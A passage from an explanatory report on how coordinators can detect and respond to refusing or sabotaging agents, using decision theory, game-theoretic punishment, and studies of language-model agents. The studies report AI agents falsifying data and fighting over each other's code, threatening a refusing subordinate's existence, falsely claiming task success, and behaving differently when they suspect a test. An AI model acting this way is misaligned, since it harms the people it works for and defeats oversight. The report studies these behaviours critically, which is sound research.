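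How many false alarms the agent can tolerate depends on the task. Some analysts who used EMBERS wanted as many alerts as possible and filtered them themselves. Others wanted only reliable ones, for example to study whether disruptions in oil markets led to unrest. EMBERS let them adjust the balance between quantity and reliability. An agent that asks a person to check each alert could accept more false alarms than one that reroutes trucks automatically.

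The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with PRIO on a fund that would use a conflict index to help release money before a food crisis. The fund had not started operating when PRIO wrote its report on 2025. PRIO knows that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, but the governments rarely say how. So there is little evidence about whether the forecasts lead to better decisions, although outsiders can check their accuracy.

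## Choosing a response when the evidence is uncertain

A delivery planner can route trucks around a protest without knowing who will march or why. The warehouse coordinator has a harder choice, because the best response to a late worker depends on the worker's type. The coordinator can still act before it is sure of the type. It can estimate the loss from each response for each type, weight each loss by the probability it assigns to that type, and choose the response with the lowest total.

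### Nine responses

The coordinator's options range from doing nothing to taking the worker's side.

| Response | In the warehouse | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Assign the next count as usual | Any sabotage continues |
| Ask | Ask the worker why its counts are late | A saboteur can lie, and now knows it is under suspicion |
| Change the plan | Load the truck later, so that a late count does no harm | The truck leaves late even if the count arrives on time |
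| Negotiate | Offer to clear people out of the aisle in return for punctual counts | Workers may learn to hold back to get better terms |
| Reassign | Give the counts to another worker | The new worker may meet the same obstacle or have the same objection |
| Add a backup | Have a second worker repeat some of the counts | The backup takes time, and a copy of the same model may make the same mistakes |
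| Limit access | Stop the worker from editing stock records, or suspend it | An innocent worker can't do its job |
| Tell a human | Send the evidence to the warehouse manager | A manager who gets many false alarms may stop reading them |
| Support the objection | Urge the manager to fix what the worker objects to | The objection may be mistaken, or a pretext |

The last response belongs on the list because, as with the guide dog, a refusal may show that the plan itself is wrong.

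### Choosing the lowest expected cost

After two late counts, the coordinator's belief was 0.29 for "compliant", 0.56 for "objecting" and 0.15 for "undermining". Say it is considering three of the responses, with the costs below. (The costs are invented, and the unit could be hours of lost work.)

| | Compliant | Objecting | Undermining | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 6 | 40 | 9.5 |
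| Ask | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5.4 |
| Suspend | 10 | 12 | 2 | 9.9 |

Asking an agent to explain itself takes a little time and usually settles an honest objection. It is much less effective against a saboteur, who can invent an excuse and continue. Suspending the agent stops a saboteur, but if the agent was honest, its useful work is lost.

The expected cost of a response $a$ is

$$E[C(a)] = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, C(a, \theta)$$

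where $b(\theta)$ is the probability of type $\theta$ and $C(a,\theta)$ is the cost of the response for that type. For asking, this is 0.29 × 1 + 0.56 × 1 + 0.15 × 30, or about 5.4. (The expected costs in the table use unrounded probabilities.) Asking wins, although for a compliant worker it would be cheaper to carry on, and for an undermining one it would be far cheaper to suspend.

The most probable type doesn't determine the best response by itself. "Undermining" is the least likely of the three types, yet it accounts for most of the expected loss from carrying on. If sabotage did twice as much damage, so that the loss from it was 80 if the agent carried on and 60 if it asked, suspension would have the lowest expected loss, at 9.9 against 10.0 for asking.

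The calculation also compares only the options someone included. If the coordinator could both ask the worker and have a second worker repeat the counts, with losses of 4, 4 and 10 in the three cases, the expected loss would be 4.9, lower than for only asking the worker.

### What better evidence is worth

If the coordinator knew the worker's type for certain, it would carry on with a compliant worker (a loss of 0), ask an objecting one (a loss of 1), and suspend an undermining one (a loss of 2). Weighting these losses by the coordinator's belief gives an expected loss of about 0.9. Certainty would therefore reduce the expected loss from about 5.4 to 0.9, a difference of about 4.6 before rounding. Decision theorists call this reduction the *value of perfect information*, and it is the most that any investigation could be worth for this one decision.

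Real tests are imperfect, so they are worth less than a perfect one. Suppose the coordinator can recount one shelf itself. An undermining worker reports a wrong number for a shelf 60% of the time, and any other worker does so 5% of the time. If the recount shows that the worker's number is wrong, the probability of undermining rises from 15% to 68%, and suspension becomes the best response. If the number is right, the probability falls to 7%, and asking remains best. Averaged over both results, the expected loss falls to 3.3, so the recount is worth about 2.1.

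Waiting for more late counts helps much less. The table shows what happens if every further count is late.

| Late counts in a row | Chance of undermining | Expected cost of asking | Expected cost of suspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 12% | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 4% | 2.3 | 11.6 |

With these figures, suspension is better than asking only if the probability of undermining is above about 24% to 28%, depending on how the remaining probability is split between the other two types. Late counts alone never raise it that high, because they are stronger evidence of "objecting" than of "undermining". After ten late counts, the coordinator is nearly certain that the worker is resisting, but has less reason to suspend it than after two.

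With the doubled damage, the coordinator would suspend the worker after the second or third late count but go back to asking after the fourth. A rule such as "suspend after five late counts" would do the opposite. To justify suspension, the coordinator needs evidence that is more likely to come from a saboteur than from an objector, such as wrong numbers.

### Planning several steps ahead

So far the coordinator has made a single choice. In practice it will choose again tomorrow, and today's response affects what it will know by then and perhaps how the worker will behave. A partially observable Markov decision process, the model behind the tiger game, covers both effects. After taking action $a$ and making observation $o$, the coordinator updates its belief:

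$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state, which includes the worker's type and may also include whether the worker knows that somebody is checking its counts. $T$ gives the chance that the action changes the state from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ gives the chance of the observation in the new state. The coordinator then chooses the action that minimises

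$$V(b) = \min_a \left[ \sum_s b(s)\, C(a, s) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\, V(b') \right]$$

The first sum is the same expected loss as before. The second is the loss the coordinator expects later, averaged over what it might observe. The factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives later losses less weight.

Information is more valuable when it can also inform later decisions. If recounting the shelf cost 8, it wouldn't be worthwhile for one decision. But if the coordinator faced the same choice on five days and would otherwise learn nothing new, one recount could save about 2.1 each day, or 10.7 in total before discounting.

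It can also make a harsh response less attractive. Suppose suspending an objecting worker creates a 20% chance that it will start undermining the work when it returns, causing a loss of 40. This adds 8 to the expected loss of suspending an objector and raises the overall expected loss of suspension from 9.9 to 14.4, which makes suspension worse than doing nothing.

A test can also change the worker's behaviour. If a saboteur learned about the recounts and let only 10% of its numbers be wrong, asking would still be slightly better than suspending, even after a recount found a wrong number. The recount would then be no help in choosing between them, though it would still have done some good if it led the worker to sabotage less.

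### Why one false alarm can end cooperation

An observer may also punish an agent to influence what it does next. The threat of punishment can make cooperation worthwhile even for agents that care only about themselves. Under *grim trigger*, the harshest version, each player cooperates until somebody defects and then never cooperates again. Suppose a player gets 3 points a round while everyone cooperates, at most 5 in a round when it defects, and 1 in every round of punishment. A player that defects gains at most 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round, so it does no better by defecting if it values each round at least half as much as the one before.

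Grim trigger works if everyone sees exactly what the others do, but if they sometimes make mistakes, it eventually punishes someone who did nothing wrong. A compliant worker in the warehouse is late with 10% of its counts. If lateness is independent from count to count, a coordinator that permanently cut off every worker after one late count would lose more than half of its compliant workers within seven counts. *Forgiver* strategies avoid this by returning to cooperation after a defection. In simulations of a prisoner's dilemma in which players take turns, *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* found that such a strategy made up more than half of the population in every cooperative equilibrium it investigated. A strategy's success depended on how fast it could recover from a mistake without letting defectors exploit it.

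People seem to adjust to noise in a similar way. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, mostly with a one-in-eight chance that the computer would reverse a player's choice. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. Where the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, players cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in comparable games without errors.

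The successful strategies in those games were lenient (they let a first defection pass), and many were also forgiving (they tried to cooperate again after punishing). One popular strategy punished only after two defections in a row. If errors were independent, a cooperative player would defect twice in a row by accident only one time in 64, but a network fault that delays both of a day's counts would get a cooperative agent punished under this rule. When the benefit of cooperation was too small to sustain it, the players who always defected earned the most.

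In another experiment, Rand and Fudenberg let players see each other's intentions, while errors still changed the outcomes. Cooperation rose to about the same level as in games without errors, and most players responded only to what the other had intended. This is a good argument for finding out what an agent intended before punishing it.

The agent that punishes can also be the one that made the mistake. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) discusses generosity, which leaves some defections unpunished, and contrition, in which a player that defected by accident accepts the other's retaliation without retaliating in turn. By the same logic, a coordinator that has wrongly suspended a worker shouldn't treat the worker's protest as a new offence. Reminding an agent that others sometimes make mistakes may also help. In *Playing repeated games with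 large language models*, GPT-4 began cooperating again after a defection when the prompt included this reminder.

### Punishing for a limited time

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel that has to police itself while demand is uncertain. Each firm has agreed to restrict its output to keep the price high. The firms can't see each other's output, only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces but also if demand is weak.

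The firms agree on a *trigger price*. If the market price drops below it, all of them produce at the ordinary competitive level for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. All the firms suffer equally because they cannot identify a cheat.

In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks, and each price war lasts ten weeks, so the firms spend 20% of their time at war. Suppose a firm earns 10 a week in normal times and 4 during a war, for an average of 8.8. It then earns 4.8 less than average in each week of a war, or 48 less over the ten weeks. Suppose also that overproducing this week would earn the firm an extra 2 but raise the chance of a war from 2.5% to 7.5%. The added risk would mean an expected loss of 2.4, which is more than the gain, so the firm keeps to the agreement.

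Oddly, no firm ever cheats under this arrangement. Every firm can work out that the others had no reason to overproduce, so they all know that a low price came from weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

An observer that minimised expected loss case by case would never start such a price war, since each one punishes the innocent and harms the punisher too. If the other agents knew this, they could exploit it. The observer therefore has to consider how a punishment rule will change other agents' behaviour when they expect it, as well as the harm it does in each case. Green and Porter think American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their model quite well, though they describe its assumptions as restrictive. The coordinator has an advantage over the firms because it can check one worker without punishing all the workers.

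In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), players agree to choose their actions with certain probabilities but see only the actions themselves. Similarly, a coordinator sees how many times a worker was late but not how often it is willing to be late. Each player continuously runs a statistical test of whether the others are keeping to the agreed probabilities, and switches permanently to punishment only once the test finds enough evidence that they aren't.

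One version of the test keeps the chance of ever punishing a cooperative group below a chosen limit, however long the game lasts. It also detects any sufficiently large deviation in a finite time on average. Small deviations can go undetected, but a player can't gain much from them.

Slow detection weakens the threat of punishment, because a player can gain from deviating until the test detects it. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, cooperation gives a payoff of 0.6, punishment 0.2 and the best possible outcome 1, with a 5% limit on false punishment. If detection takes one round on average, the condition that Capitaine and colleagues derive requires players to value the next round at least 54% as much as the current one. If detection takes 20 rounds on average, the minimum rises to 97%.

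This test's guarantee covers only players who deviate in the same way throughout, so it excludes an agent that behaves well for a while and then defects. A second version, which tests each block of rounds separately, covers every kind of deviation but has no overall limit on false punishment. If each block had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 blocks would be 63%.

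Limited punishment also seems to do better in *revision games*, in which players can change their planned actions until a deadline. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compared limited retaliation with grim trigger at error rates of 2%, 10% and 30%, and concluded that forgiveness is crucial in noisy settings.

Punishment also uses up the punisher's resources, and noise can make the losses outweigh the benefits. In an experiment described in *The cost of noise* (2021), people contributed to a shared fund and could pay to fine each other. When each unit spent on a fine took exactly three from the target, players earned an average of 10.1 units a round. When it took a random amount that ranged from zero to six and averaged three, they earned 5.6. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) reports a similar result from a model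 in which people use reputation to decide whom to help. If people misjudge each other or fail to help when they meant to, punishment often leaves everyone worse off than if nobody cooperated.

### An agent that learns whom to punish

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) built agents that learn to recognise defection and stop punishing when punishment isn't working. The agents play *partially observable Markov games*, which extend the decision process above to several agents, each with its own view of the world and its own reward.

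Each agent first trains a neural network, the *defection predictor*, to judge another agent's actions. The network's inputs are what the first agent observes and what everyone else is doing. It learns, without examples labeled as defection, which of the other agent's actions would reduce the first agent's reward the most. It outputs a probability $\sigma(a)$ for each action the other agent could take. Training also rewards spread-out probabilities, so that the network doesn't settle too early on one action.

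Once this training is finished, the agent fixes the network and uses it in play:

1. The agent looks up the probability of the action that the other agent took. If the other agent had four actions to choose from, anything above 25% counts as a defection.
2. It decides at random whether to punish, with probability $p$.
3. If it punishes, the strength of the punishment is $w = \sigma(a) / \max \sigma$, so the most harmful action gets the full penalty and milder ones get less. The punisher pays $w$ times a fixed cost, and the other agent loses $w$ times a fixed fine.
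4. The agent divides time into windows and checks after each one whether the other agent's rate of defection has fallen. It then sets $p$ to 1 minus the share of past windows in which punishment failed. If punishment failed in three of five windows, $p$ is 0.4.

A window counts as a failure if defections were at least as frequent as in the previous window, or close to their earlier average. If defections are already rare, the window doesn't count as a failure, because the threat may be keeping them rare.

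Tang and colleagues first tried this on a public goods game with five players. Each player can contribute one unit to a fund, which triples in value before the players divide it equally. A contributor gets back only 0.6 of its unit and loses 0.4. If the other four players all fine a player that contributes nothing, each fine has to be more than 0.1 to make contributing worthwhile. In the experiments, the agents cooperated fully with fines of 0.3 or more, even when punishing was expensive. With fines of 0.2, they cooperated fully only when punishing cost 0.4 or less.

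They then tested the method in four games on a grid:

- In the Coin Game, two agents gain a point for any coin they pick up, but taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other two points.
- In a snow-clearing game, an agent that clears a pile gives all four agents 6 points and pays 4 itself, so each would prefer that another did the work.
- In a stag hunt, at least two of the four agents have to work together to catch a stag worth 10 shared points. An agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point.
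- In a foraging game with 12 agents, some can pick forbidden berries worth 4 points, but this permanently reduces the value of everyone else's berries from 3 points to 1.

The agents earned the highest total rewards in all four games, compared with agents that could also punish but were trained with seven other learning methods. One of those methods gave agents a bonus for punishing according to a group norm. In the Coin Game, its agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

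To see which part of the method mattered, the researchers removed the trained predictor in one version and kept $p$ at 1 in another.

| Total reward | Coin Game | Snow clearing | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
| Without the trained predictor | 0.01 | 31.80 | 0.01 | 60.65 |
| Always punishing defection | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |

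The predictor was essential, but adjusting $p$ hardly changed the totals when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting and there was little left to punish. The adjustment made a difference against programs with fixed behaviour. When a program always defected, the agent that adjusted $p$ punished it at first and then stopped, while the version that always punished kept reducing its own total without achieving anything.

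A punisher that gives up would learn to leave alone any agent that could withstand the early punishments without changing its behaviour. In these tests, the opponents that could learn moved towards cooperation, but none was designed to resist until the punishments stopped.

In a version of the public goods game that allowed partial contributions, the penalties increased with the harm done. The punishment weight was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two small contributions, and 0 for contributing in full.

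For detecting rebellion, the bigger problem is that the method defines defection as an action that hurts the observer's reward, regardless of why the other agent took it. The robot that stopped because of an obstacle behind its partner also delayed the delivery, so an observer rewarded only for fast deliveries could learn to fine it. The 25% rule could also count the least helpful of several helpful actions as defection, because probabilities add up to 1 and at least one action is always above the average unless all are equal.

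Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method only in fairly simple environments. The method could suit a shared resource where everyone agrees on what counts as taking too much, but it would be a poor way to handle a worker that may have a good reason to refuse.

### When repression provokes or hides revolt

Governments face the coordinator's problem on a larger scale, and researchers disagree about how well repression works. *Rebel Motivations and Repression* (Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr, 2022) offers a model that helps explain why. Each citizen gets an imprecise signal of the government's strength and decides whether to rebel. The revolt succeeds if the share of citizens who join exceeds the government's strength, measured on the same scale. Repression raises $c$, the cost of joining relative to the reward.

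Some people rebel for justice or a part in making history, and these rewards don't shrink when shared. Others rebel for money or power, which the winners have to divide. In the model, the first kind of revolt succeeds if the government's strength is below $1 - c$, and the second if it is below $e^{-c}$. Raising $c$ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the first limit from 0.80 to 0.50 and the second from 0.82 to 0.61.

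Repression deters both kinds of rebel, but it has less effect on those who rebel for spoils, because when some of them are frightened away, the rest can expect larger shares. Better jobs would have the same effect as repression in this model, because people would have more to lose by rebelling.

Repression can also make people angrier, which raises the reward for resisting. The result depends on Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr's assumption that the cost of resisting rises faster than the reward, which rules out an immediate backlash.

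They allow for a delayed one. Repression often leaves behind a committed core that will rebel again whatever the others do. According to a study they cite by Karen Rasler, Iran's government seemed to have put down the protests before the revolution, but the movement later rebuilt around such a core. In one of their examples, $c$ is 0.2 and a fifth of the population belongs to the core. For rebels who want justice, the limit then rises from 0.80 to about 0.84, so a government with a strength of 0.82 would survive the first revolt but fall to the second.

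The model takes the core as given, so it doesn't show how often repression creates one, but it suggests why field studies disagree. Governments have more reason to repress movements that repression easily deters, and in the model those movements are also less likely to succeed in the first place. A study that ignored governments' motives would therefore overestimate the effect of repression, and studies of different conflicts could get different answers even if all were done well.

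Repression can also hide a revolt without ending it. Epstein's simulated citizens obeyed while the police were near, and Kuran's citizens kept quiet until opposition looked safe. Artificial agents that learn from punishment could behave similarly. In the games that Tang and colleagues used, an agent could punish only those it could see, so others could defect out of its sight without it punishing them. Tang and colleagues don't report whether any agents learned to do this.

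Asking the worker, the coordinator's best option, would be much less useful if workers hid their resistance. The loss from asking an objecting worker is only 1 because the worker explains what is wrong. If workers had seen the coordinator suspend others for objecting, they might give a false excuse, and the objection would keep causing delays. The loss from asking an objector would then be 7, made up of 6 for carrying on and 1 for the question. The expected loss from asking would rise from 5.4 to 8.8, only slightly better than the 9.5 for carrying on without asking.

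## How AI agents treat teammates that refuse or defect

The warehouse coordinator asked the late worker for an explanation because it had worked out the loss from each response. Language-model agents rarely do this calculation unless someone builds it in. Hidden-role games measure how well they spot a traitor, and a few other experiments show how they behave after a teammate cheats, commits sabotage or refuses.

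An agent can fail to notice that a teammate is resisting, notice but mistake the reason, or understand the resistance and still respond badly, for example by threatening the teammate. Better monitoring would fix only the first of these failures.

### One greedy agent and a shared resource

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, put one uncooperative agent into a group of four that share a resource, such as a fishery. In each round the agents negotiate in ordinary language, then decide how much to take. A run lasts 12 rounds unless the resource runs out first. The uncooperative agent follows one of six strategies:

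- *Greedy exploitation*: it takes more than its share.
- *Strategic deception*: it makes cooperative promises that it plans to break.
- *Threat*: it uses threats to make the others give way.
- *Punishment*: it harms agents that break the rules or compete with it, even at a cost to itself.
- *First-mover advantage*: it acts early, so that the others have to accept what is left.
- *Panic buying*: it takes too much because it fears that the others are about to.

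A language model wrote several plans for each strategy, threw out those that broke the rules, and scored the rest. The agent then followed the best plan, which the model revised after every round. The table shows how many rounds the resource lasted on average, with all six strategies combined.

| Model | All four cooperate | One does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
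| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Cooperative agents kept the resource perfectly stable only when they were built on one of the two GPT models, although the paper's abstract omits this limit. Agents built on Mistral 7B used up the resource in a single round with no saboteur among them, so a collapse in a team like that is not evidence of a rebel.

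Greedy and first-mover agents exhausted the resource fastest, while deceptive ones took longer. Punishment did the least damage because it starts only after another agent takes too much, but it can still be far out of proportion. In one plan, the punisher warns that it will take 40 units a round if anyone takes more than 8. Another agent takes 15, and the punisher takes 40 in every remaining round. This is grim trigger again, except that it harms the whole group for one agent's excess.

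The survival times don't show whether the other three agents noticed what was happening. Some of the defection was open. One greedy agent planned to announce "Going all in from the start" and take 25 units a round, when agents in the fully cooperative GPT runs averaged 10. The scoring step still gave this plan the maximum score for being hard to detect. The others may have known who was emptying the fishery but been unable to stop it, since they could only talk and adjust their own catches.

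In the 2026 version of the paper, Kulshreshtha and colleagues ran a more direct test of defences based on language models, which detected some of the uncooperative behaviours but largely missed others. Human annotators recognised the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 runs, but they knew what they were looking for.

### A teammate that falsifies data

*How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, describes a team that noticed a traitor among its members. Six agents, all running GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, shared a computer and worked on a study of random networks that they believed was for publication. The team had a coordinator, an auditor, an analyst and three simulation leads, and the roles were shuffled for each run.

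In six runs, one of the five agents, Agent F, had a private briefing that told it to distort the data and the report. In five control runs, it had no such briefing. F had refused direct instructions to commit fraud, so the briefing presented the distortions as "non-negotiable scientific standards" and told F to be suspicious of its teammates. F therefore had no need to fake loyalty. It behaved like someone objecting on principle, though the standards it defended were false.

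The outcome depended on F's role. As the analyst, F divided every measurement by a logarithm, which shrank the results. The team noticed the distortion but mistook it for a documentation problem. The auditor complained that the step was undocumented, so F documented it and left it in. The auditor then checked that the altered numbers were consistent with each other and approved them.

When F was the simulation lead, it corrupted the raw data, which the others could check against theory or their own calculations. In one run, the auditor found the problem in F's code before F had produced any results. The coordinator ordered F to correct it, escalating six times, but F refused. The analyst then left out F's data, and the team submitted an incomplete study. This protected the results but let one agent block a third of the work.

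In another run, the coordinator and F each automated their side of the dispute without being told to. The coordinator wrote a script that undid F's changes, and F wrote one that changed the other agents' results back. The coordinator then began overwriting F's whole program, and F tried to alter the coordinator's script.

F did the most damage as the auditor, which gave it a reason to go into everyone's code. Its teammates kept reversing its changes, but F restored them at least six times, and the run ended with the corrupted version in place. The teammates had found the sabotage and understood what was wrong with the data, but they lacked a lasting response, such as taking away F's access. The post proposes testing a coordinator with the authority to reassign agents, which the coordinator in this run apparently didn't have.

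Eleven runs with one model on one task can't show how common any of these outcomes is. The post doesn't report how often the agents suspected an innocent F in the control runs, so the auditor's false alarm rate is unknown. The auditor's focus on documentation may have come from its instructions, as the post's author suspects.

### Reasoning about an opponent that has defected

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested whether language models, like people, tend to think harder about someone who has just betrayed them. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which models from OpenAI and Google (and in the last tournament Anthropic) played against each other and against fixed strategies such as grim trigger. The models wrote a reason for each move, nearly 32,000 in all. Two language models then judged whether each reason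 in a 10% sample included a hypothesis about the opponent.

| | Google's Gemini models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the opponent after it cooperates | 78.5% | 87.1% |
| Reasons about the opponent after it defects | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Retaliates, having reasoned about the opponent | 96.6% | 76.2% |
| Retaliates without having done so | 84.9% | 0% |

The OpenAI and Gemini models both reasoned about their opponents slightly less after a defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros's figures show a larger drop for Gemini, although they write that it was larger for OpenAI. OpenAI's drop of 2.5 points could easily be chance, since only 149 of its sampled moves followed a defection. OpenAI's 0% figure is based on about 23 moves.

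Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that reasoning about the opponent enables OpenAI's models to retaliate. The causation could also run the other way, since a model that is going to retaliate would naturally mention what the opponent did. The reasoning could also be minimal, because one of the two judges accepted any argument based on the opponent's past moves, while the other counted only explicit hypotheses about the opponent's strategy. By the looser standard, "they defected, so I will defect" counts as modelling the opponent, though it includes no reasoning about why the opponent defected.

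Some models saw reasons behind moves that were random. One OpenAI model played against a program that chose its moves at random and had defected in eight of the last ten rounds. The model noticed every defection but didn't realize they were random. It took the other two moves as "some willingness to cooperate" and cooperated to encourage it.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both forgave opponents more often in a tournament made up largely of language models than in one made up mostly of fixed strategies. In both tournaments, each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. Against mostly fixed strategies, GPT-4o-mini cooperated again after 15.5% of the rounds in which its opponent had exploited it. Against mostly language models, it did so after 47.3% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 3.4% to 9.1%. Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the tournament with mostly language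 models, forgave 62.6% of the time.

Forgiving defection worked poorly when matches were short. When each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, GPT-4o-mini still cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and soon died out, while Gemini cooperated in 2.2% and took over most of the population. But a teammate that defects by mistake would do badly with Gemini, which was almost never the first to return to cooperation.

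### Threatening a subordinate that says no

When an agent refuses openly, there is nothing to detect, so any failure must lie in how the other agent interprets or responds to the refusal. Manager Coercion Bench, which the group Compassion in Machine Learning released in 2026, tests this. Its results have not been peer-reviewed.

The model under test works in an office and needs a small job done, such as tidying a data file. Only another agent, Atlas, can do it, and Atlas politely declines every time. The model can send Atlas another message, report that the job is done, or report that it failed. For each message, it labels the pressure it is applying on a nine-step scale that runs from a plain request to a threat to Atlas's existence. The instructions don't tell the model to apply pressure. Six models each attempted ten tasks three times in every version of the scenario.

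In the basic version, the model is a coordinator with no authority over Atlas. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 only rephrased the request, except for one threat in 60 conversations when the researchers repeated the test. GPT-5.2 made threats within four turns, while Grok and Gemini escalated to them steadily. DeepSeek made threats in almost every conversation, but in the longer ones it later returned to polite requests.

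Some of this may come from the design. The scenario says that Atlas will be decommissioned if it doesn't perform, so a model that brings this up is also passing on a true warning. A visible scale that ends in threats might suggest them too. When the researchers hid the scale and had another model judge the messages, the same four models made existential threats in 109 of 240 conversations, or 45% instead of 74%. (The comparison is rough, because the second figure seems to combine two versions of the scenario.)

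The researchers also varied the scenario in other ways:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The model is Atlas's manager, with the scale hidden | Existential threats from the four models rise from 109 to 166 of 240 conversations |
| Atlas has a genuine scheduling conflict | Gemini and DeepSeek still threaten it every time; Grok and GPT-5.2 ease off somewhat |
| Atlas is a copy of the model (Grok and Gemini only) | No less pressure |
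| The model has no way to report failure | Grok and Gemini each falsely claim success in at least 20 of 30 conversations |
| The instructions forbid coercion | No existential threats from any model |

The scheduling conflict is the most informative change for an agent trying to respond well to rebellion. Atlas has told the model why it can't do the job, and pressure won't free up its time. Gemini and DeepSeek either didn't understand this or ignored it. Their messages alone don't show which, but a better theory of mind would help only if they didn't understand.

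The last two rows are more encouraging. Once Grok and Gemini could report failure, their false claims of success fell to 0 and 1 out of 30, and a single instruction stopped the threats. Both changes are easy to make, but a designer has to remember to make them. Giving a model a way to report failure also did not stop it from threatening Atlas first.

The benchmark measures what models say, and no model had the chance to carry out a threat. Because Atlas always refuses, the results can't show whether threats would have worked on it or taught it to hide its next objection.

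### Guards, prisoners and rank

The manager's title increased coercion even though Atlas behaved the same way. *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) studies a much starker hierarchy, borrowed from the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners until the guards' abuse ended it early. In the paper, one language model plays a guard who has to keep order, and another plays a prisoner who wants either an extra hour in the yard or to escape.

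The instructions may make the guard abusive or respectful and the prisoner rebellious or peaceful, or give neither of them a personality. Neither agent sees the other's instructions, so a guard can recognise a rebellious prisoner only by what the prisoner says. The researchers ran 2,000 conversations with five openly available models, then dropped two models that kept mixing up their roles, which left 993 usable conversations.

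A separate program classified each message as toxic or not. The table adds up the published estimates to show how many percentage points the share of toxic messages was above or below the share in conversations where neither agent had a personality.

| | Rebellious prisoner | Peaceful prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive guard | +36 | +28 |
| Respectful guard | −2 | −10 |

Replacing a respectful guard with an abusive one made a difference of about 38 points, five times as much as replacing a peaceful prisoner with a rebellious one. The tone of these conversations therefore depended much more on the guard's instructions than on whether the prisoner resisted. Campedelli and colleagues also suggest that a very submissive prisoner may encourage abuse, because their estimate for peaceful prisoners is higher than for prisoners without a personality. Their design can't show this, since prisoners without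 a personality were only paired with guards without one.

They also tested whether one agent's hostility predicted the other's next message, and concluded that the agents were not reacting to each other. But each conversation had only 19 messages, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. In some scenarios, up to a quarter of conversations did show an effect, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

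When the goal was to escape, prisoners played by Llama 3 did not try to persuade the guard in 91% of conversations. They had more success with the modest request, which Llama 3's guards granted 65% of the time. A guard that watched only for escape attempts would have concluded that nearly all its prisoners were content to stay, even when their goal was to escape.

FBK Magazine's *I Want to Break Free!* (2026), published by the research institute behind the study, reports on an expanded version with GPT-4.1 and 2,400 conversations. The guard's personality again had the most influence on toxicity, and some abuse appeared even when neither agent was given a personality. The article calls this abuse spontaneous, but the models were still assigned the roles of guard and prisoner, and their training text probably contains many stories of guards abusing prisoners.

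Rank also affects whether an agent resists. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study in which six language models played pairs such as a principal and a teacher, or a manager and an employee, in hundreds of conversations. Lower-status agents were easier to persuade and more likely to comply with harmful requests. A manager agent might therefore hear few objections because its subordinates defer to it, even when they should refuse.

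### Developers and the suspicion of a test

In the coercion test, the Claude models always dealt with a subordinate from their own developer, which complicates reading their split from the other models as a difference between developers. The subordinate, Atlas, was Claude Haiku 4.5 in every version except those where it was a copy of Grok or Gemini. A shared developer probably doesn't explain the split, since Grok and Gemini were no gentler with copies of themselves, but nobody tested Claude with a subordinate from another company.

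Models from the same developer also don't seem to behave reliably the same way from one test to another. Gemini was harsh and Claude mild in both the office and the prisoner's dilemma, but OpenAI's models were too trusting in the tournaments, while GPT-5.2 was the quickest to threaten Atlas. The tournaments used smaller and much older models, so the difference could be due to the model or the task. Either way, knowing who made an agent is a poor substitute for testing it in the role it will have.

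Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. In the coercion study, the researchers could read the full reasoning of only one model, DeepSeek. It suspected a test in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager and 4 of 30 as a coordinator, but its threats stayed near the maximum in both roles. If anything, it was more likely to reach the top of the scale when suspicious. In the prison study, agents were told in half the scenarios that researchers were observing them, which made little difference to the abuse.

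Neither result rules out the opposite effect in other models. Some models in the peer-preservation experiments behaved properly only when they thought people were monitoring them. If Claude recognised the office scenario as a test and was more polite to Atlas as a result, the researchers could have known only if Claude had said so.

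## Testing whether a detector works

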